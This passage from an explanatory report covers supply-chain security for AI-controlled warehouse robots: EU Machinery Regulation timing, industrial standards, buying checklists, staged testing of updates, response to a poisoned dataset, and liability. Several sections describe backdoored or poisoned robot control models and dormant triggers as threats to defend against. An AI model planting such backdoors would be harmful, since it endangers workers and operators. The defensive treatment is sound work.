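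The draft also requires a machine to enter a safe state as soon as it detects corrupted safety data. This is much harder for a walking humanoid than for a fixed arm. The draft's worked examples are a packaging machine and a radio-controlled crane, so humanoid makers will have to solve this problem largely on their own.

Manufacturers wanted more time. The *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) from CECIMO, the machine-tool makers' association, asked for the security rules to take effect at the same time as the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, almost 11 months later than scheduled. In IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the industry groups put the cost of compliance at over €1 million for each platform architecture. In CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*, the European trade unions replied that extra time must not reduce workers'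 safety.

The Commission sided with the unions on timing. Its officials said they foresaw no delay, according to draft minutes from April, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). An Interempresas article of 3 November, *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, still gave 20 January as the start date. But the industry's complaint about the standard was fair. CENELEC, the body responsible for the standard, had aimed to publish it in October, but the draft was still at its final vote on 5 October. Makers have had the legal text since 2023, but they may have only weeks to work with the finished standard before the start date.

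### When the safety function is an AI model

A camera system that recognises people and triggers a protective stop is a safety function based on machine learning. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess such functions if they have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) takes this to cover any machine that uses machine learning for safety. Industry groups have called the wording unclear. Their criticism has some merit, because a detector whose weights never change after sale doesn't obviously evolve. A maker should settle with an assessment body whether the requirement applies before finishing the design.

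The warehouse robot's VLA moves the arm but isn't meant to prevent injury. If the separate safety functions work as intended, the VLA probably needs no outside assessment under this rule, even though it is the part most exposed to poisoned data.

AI-specific rules for machinery will come later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempted machinery from most of the AI Act in July. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements will cover only high-risk AI systems, such as certain safety components, and should reflect the AI Act's articles on data quality and cybersecurity, which mention poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components.

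Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the interim period. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. The danger is real, but most of the gap would exist even if machinery had stayed under the AI Act, because the law that moved it out also postponed the Act's rules for AI in products from August 2027 to August 2028. The move will create a further gap only if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker rules. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, adds that the general safety requirements still apply to machines with AI in the meantime.

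### What the industrial standards leave out

Laws set out what a maker must achieve, and standards give engineers a way to achieve it. The two families of standards that matter most for robots are IEC 62443, which covers the security of industrial equipment, and ISO 10218, which covers the safety of industrial robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 was the first to include requirements on security threats that could affect safety.

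| Standard | Who follows it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443-4-1 | Product makers | A development process that includes threat analysis, security testing and repair of reported flaws |
| IEC 62443-4-2 | Component makers | Features such as access control and integrity checks |
| IEC 62443-3-3 | System designers | Similar protection across the whole system, at one of four levels |
| IEC 62443-2-4 | Integrators and maintenance firms | Secure installation, configuration and remote support |
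| ISO 10218-1 | Robot makers | Reliable safety functions, and protection against threats to them |
| ISO 10218-2 | Integrators | A risk assessment of the finished installation, including tools, loads and people |

An integrator combines a robot and other parts into a working installation. The four levels in IEC 62443-3-3 describe the attacker, from someone who causes trouble by accident to a well-funded group with specialist skills. ISO 10218 applies to the warehouse robot's arm, and another standard, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks, applies to its wheeled base.

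None of these standards contains a test that would find a backdoor in trained weights. An integrity check under IEC 62443 is the same for a checkpoint as for any other file, and ISO 10218 addresses the model's mistakes only through external limits on speed, force and access to the robot.

Government guidance partly fills this gap. The UK's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, tells organisations to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use and to justify using a poorly documented one. The European standards body ETSI has since turned the code into a standard, EN 304 223. *AI Data Security*, issued in May 2025 by American agencies and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends provenance records, hashes and signatures for training data.

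*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from December 2025, is the guidance closest to robotics. American, Australian and other agencies wrote it for operators of industrial equipment. It advises them to ask vendors how their products use AI, to keep people in charge of important decisions, and not to rely on large language models for safety decisions. This is good advice, but a supplier can ignore it unless a customer puts it in a contract.

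### Buying the warehouse robot

Suppose the company wants 100 of these robots. Before it compares prices, it could ask each maker:

- Who can send commands or updates to the robot, from which countries, and can the owner refuse them?
- When will security updates end, and which functions stop if the cloud service closes?
- Which base checkpoint and datasets went into the model?
- Who made each motor controller, and which firmware version does it run?
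- What does the robot do after each kind of stop if it is holding a crate?
- Can the owner install a fine-tuned checkpoint without switching off secure boot?

An honest "we don't know" about the training data of a public checkpoint is acceptable, because the robot maker may have no way to find out. The same answer about motor controllers is more worrying, because the robot maker chose and bought them.

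The contract should include the maker's important answers as binding commitments. The company would want an SBOM and an AI BOM with every release, prompt notice of break-ins at the maker or its suppliers, and updates for as long as the company plans to keep the robots. Remote access should be off until the owner switches it on for a particular repair. The maker should also agree to give notice before it changes a motor controller or base model, because otherwise a robot sold under the same name could contain different parts the following year.

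The contract should have a separate clause on fine-tuning, stating which changes to the model the maker has allowed for. Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial if the maker did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require measures such as new guards. Training a robot to handle knives might qualify, but training it on a new colour of tote probably would not.

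When the robots arrive, staff can compare the model files and firmware versions with the maker's list, change default passwords, and save a copy of the safety settings. They should also test how the robots move, using a tape measure and a stopwatch to check speed. At 250 millimetres per second, the base should take 10 seconds to cover 2.5 metres. If altered firmware reports only 80% of the true speed, the base will cover that distance in 8 seconds while the display still shows 250 millimetres per second. A qualified person should also trigger every protective stop, with and without a load.

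Buyers should put the robots on their own network. IEC 62443 calls such a group a zone and the controlled connections between zones conduits. The fleet might need only two conduits, one to the warehouse's order system and one to the maker's update server. The safety controllers should be in a separate zone, where the computer running the VLA cannot reprogram them. These zones would limit what a thief could do with stolen ROS 2 keys, but they would not stop a Bluetooth attack from the next aisle, so staff should turn Bluetooth off after setup if the robot allows it.

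### Trying updates and new models

Trying each update on one robot first will catch an obvious fault, such as a robot that no longer starts. Rarer faults take longer to appear. Suppose an update causes a dangerous movement once in every 200 operating hours on average. One robot working 16 hours a day would run for 112 hours in a week, and the chance of seeing the fault would be

1 − e^(−112/200) ≈ 43%

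Five robots would raise it to about 94%. The company could therefore update one robot for a day, then five for a week, and then the rest. For an urgent security fix, it might shorten the trial and block the vulnerable connection until every robot has the new version. A trial will not catch a planted change that stays dormant until after the trial ends.

A new checkpoint needs more testing than most software updates because fine-tuning for one task can make a model worse at another. If the old model succeeds 95% of the time and the new one 90%, the company would need about 435 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. At one run a minute, that is a little over seven hours per version. The tests should use the same scenes for both versions and include old tasks as well as the new one.

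### When a part turns out to be bad

Imagine that the publisher of the "shelf-demos" dataset announces that three of its episodes contained a trigger. The company's AI BOM shows that it used the dataset to train the model on 60 of its robots. A sensible response would be:

1. Have the 60 robots put down their loads, then stop them and keep people away.
2. Disconnect them from other systems, and save the checkpoint, logs and camera images before changing anything.
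3. Go back to a version trained without the dataset, after checking that this version has no known flaws of its own.
4. Test that version on one robot, then return the others to work in groups.
5. Tell the robot maker, and anyone who received a copy of the model.
6. Search the saved logs for the trigger, to find out whether it ever appeared.

Reinstalling everything at once would get the robots working sooner but could destroy the evidence. If an attacker stole a signing key or tampered with the firmware, going back to an old model won't help. The company would have to replace the keys, and perhaps some of the hardware, before trusting the robots again.

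To prepare for such a day, the company can keep an older checkpoint that it has already tested and practise switching to it once a year. It also needs a way to move goods without the robots, or managers will be under pressure to restart them too early.

### Measures and remaining risks

No supplier can remove all the risk from its own part. The table shows what a buyer can reasonably expect at each layer.

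| Layer | What the supplier should do | Evidence to request | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Record contributors and review episodes | A list of datasets, with a hash for each episode | A poisoned episode looks normal |
| Control model | Sign all the model's files and test each release | The signature, AI BOM and test results, including failures | The model has a backdoor with an unknown trigger |
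| ROS 2 and libraries | Pin versions and rebuild packages independently | An SBOM with dependencies, and build provenance | The source code contains harmful code that nobody has noticed |
| Firmware and updates | Use secure boot, several signing keys and rollback protection | A demonstration of the robot rejecting an altered image | The maker signs a harmful update |
| Motor controllers | Sign firmware and protect settings | Each drive's model, firmware version and settings | A drive reports false readings |
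| Safety functions | Keep sensors and software separate from the rest | Certificates, settings and the result of each stop test | The danger is one the sensors cannot measure |
| Cloud and support | Limit each login to its owner's robots and record all access | Access logs and an independent security test | The maker misuses legitimate access |

A demonstration is usually better evidence than a document. A maker can write "secure boot enabled" in a brochure without proving it, but a buyer who watches the robot reject an altered software image knows that at least one check works.

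### A large manufacturer and a small laboratory

A company that builds 10,000 robots can afford most of these measures. If compliance costs €1 million, as the industry groups estimate, that is €100 per robot for this company but €20,000 per robot for a start-up that sells 50. The estimate may be high, because the groups were arguing for a delay, but fixed costs still favour large makers. The larger company can also demand records from its suppliers, rebuild software on its own servers and employ people to investigate alerts, though any mistake it makes reaches 10,000 robots.

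A university laboratory with two cheap SO-101 arms and a free checkpoint, for example, has no contract with the model's publisher and no power to demand anything. If the laboratory only does research and sells nothing, it is unlikely to have a manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act.

The laboratory's best protections cost little. It can load only safetensors files, pin its software versions, run downloaded code on a computer that holds no passwords, and watch every episode it records. The arms are small and weak enough that a switch within reach can stop most bad movements. If the laboratory fits a free model to a powerful industrial arm, it should add proper safety functions even if the law does not require them.

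Small laboratories also publish datasets and checkpoints that large companies may train on. These laboratories should protect their uploading accounts, sign their files and say where their data came from. These steps take hours and are probably the most useful thing the laboratories can do for anyone downstream.

### Who pays when three parties share the risk

Suppose a volunteer maintains a robot's camera driver, a company publishes the robot's model checkpoint for free, and an integrator combines them and sells the finished robot. The driver freezes on an old image, the model keeps moving the arm, and the integrator has set the safety scanner's zone too small. The arm injures a worker, and any of the three parties could have prevented it.

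European law mostly holds the business that sold the finished product liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person can claim from the robot's manufacturer, even if the defect came from free software inside the robot. A volunteer who supplied that software outside any commercial activity is exempt. The directive does not cover the warehouse's lost business, so whether the warehouse can recover that loss depends on its contracts.

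This is a reasonable starting point because the integrator earns money from the robot, knows where people will walk, and can buy insurance. It also controls the safety layer, which can prevent many injuries no matter which upstream part fails. If volunteers had to pay, many would stop publishing drivers, and robot makers would have to write their own, probably with new mistakes.

But it may take less work overall for the volunteer to fix the problem than for each integrator to handle it. If the volunteer needs 20 hours to repair the driver, and 500 integrators would each need 10 hours to work around the fault, repairing it at the source saves 4,980 hours, none of which go to the volunteer. The Cyber Resilience Act helps a little by requiring a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component to report it to the maintainer and share any fix it writes, but it does not make manufacturers pay for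 maintenance. They should pay anyway, since a modest payment from each would cost far less in total than 500 separate workarounds.

The model publisher's liability is the hardest to decide. The publisher knows more than anyone about how it trained the checkpoint, but it usually disclaims all responsibility in a free model's licence, and it can't foresee every robot that will use the model. Making publishers liable for every injury would probably stop them from releasing free models. A publisher could fairly be liable for harm caused by things only it controls, such as hiding a known problem or failing to warn users after somebody tampers with its files.

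EU law may give robot makers no right to information from their AI suppliers. Article 25 of the AI Act requires some AI suppliers to share information with the companies that build on their systems. The Digital Omnibus strengthened that article but removed machinery from its scope, and Article 25 is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation by 2028. Unless the Commission adds something similar, a robot maker will have to obtain the information by contract, which is difficult when the model was a free download.
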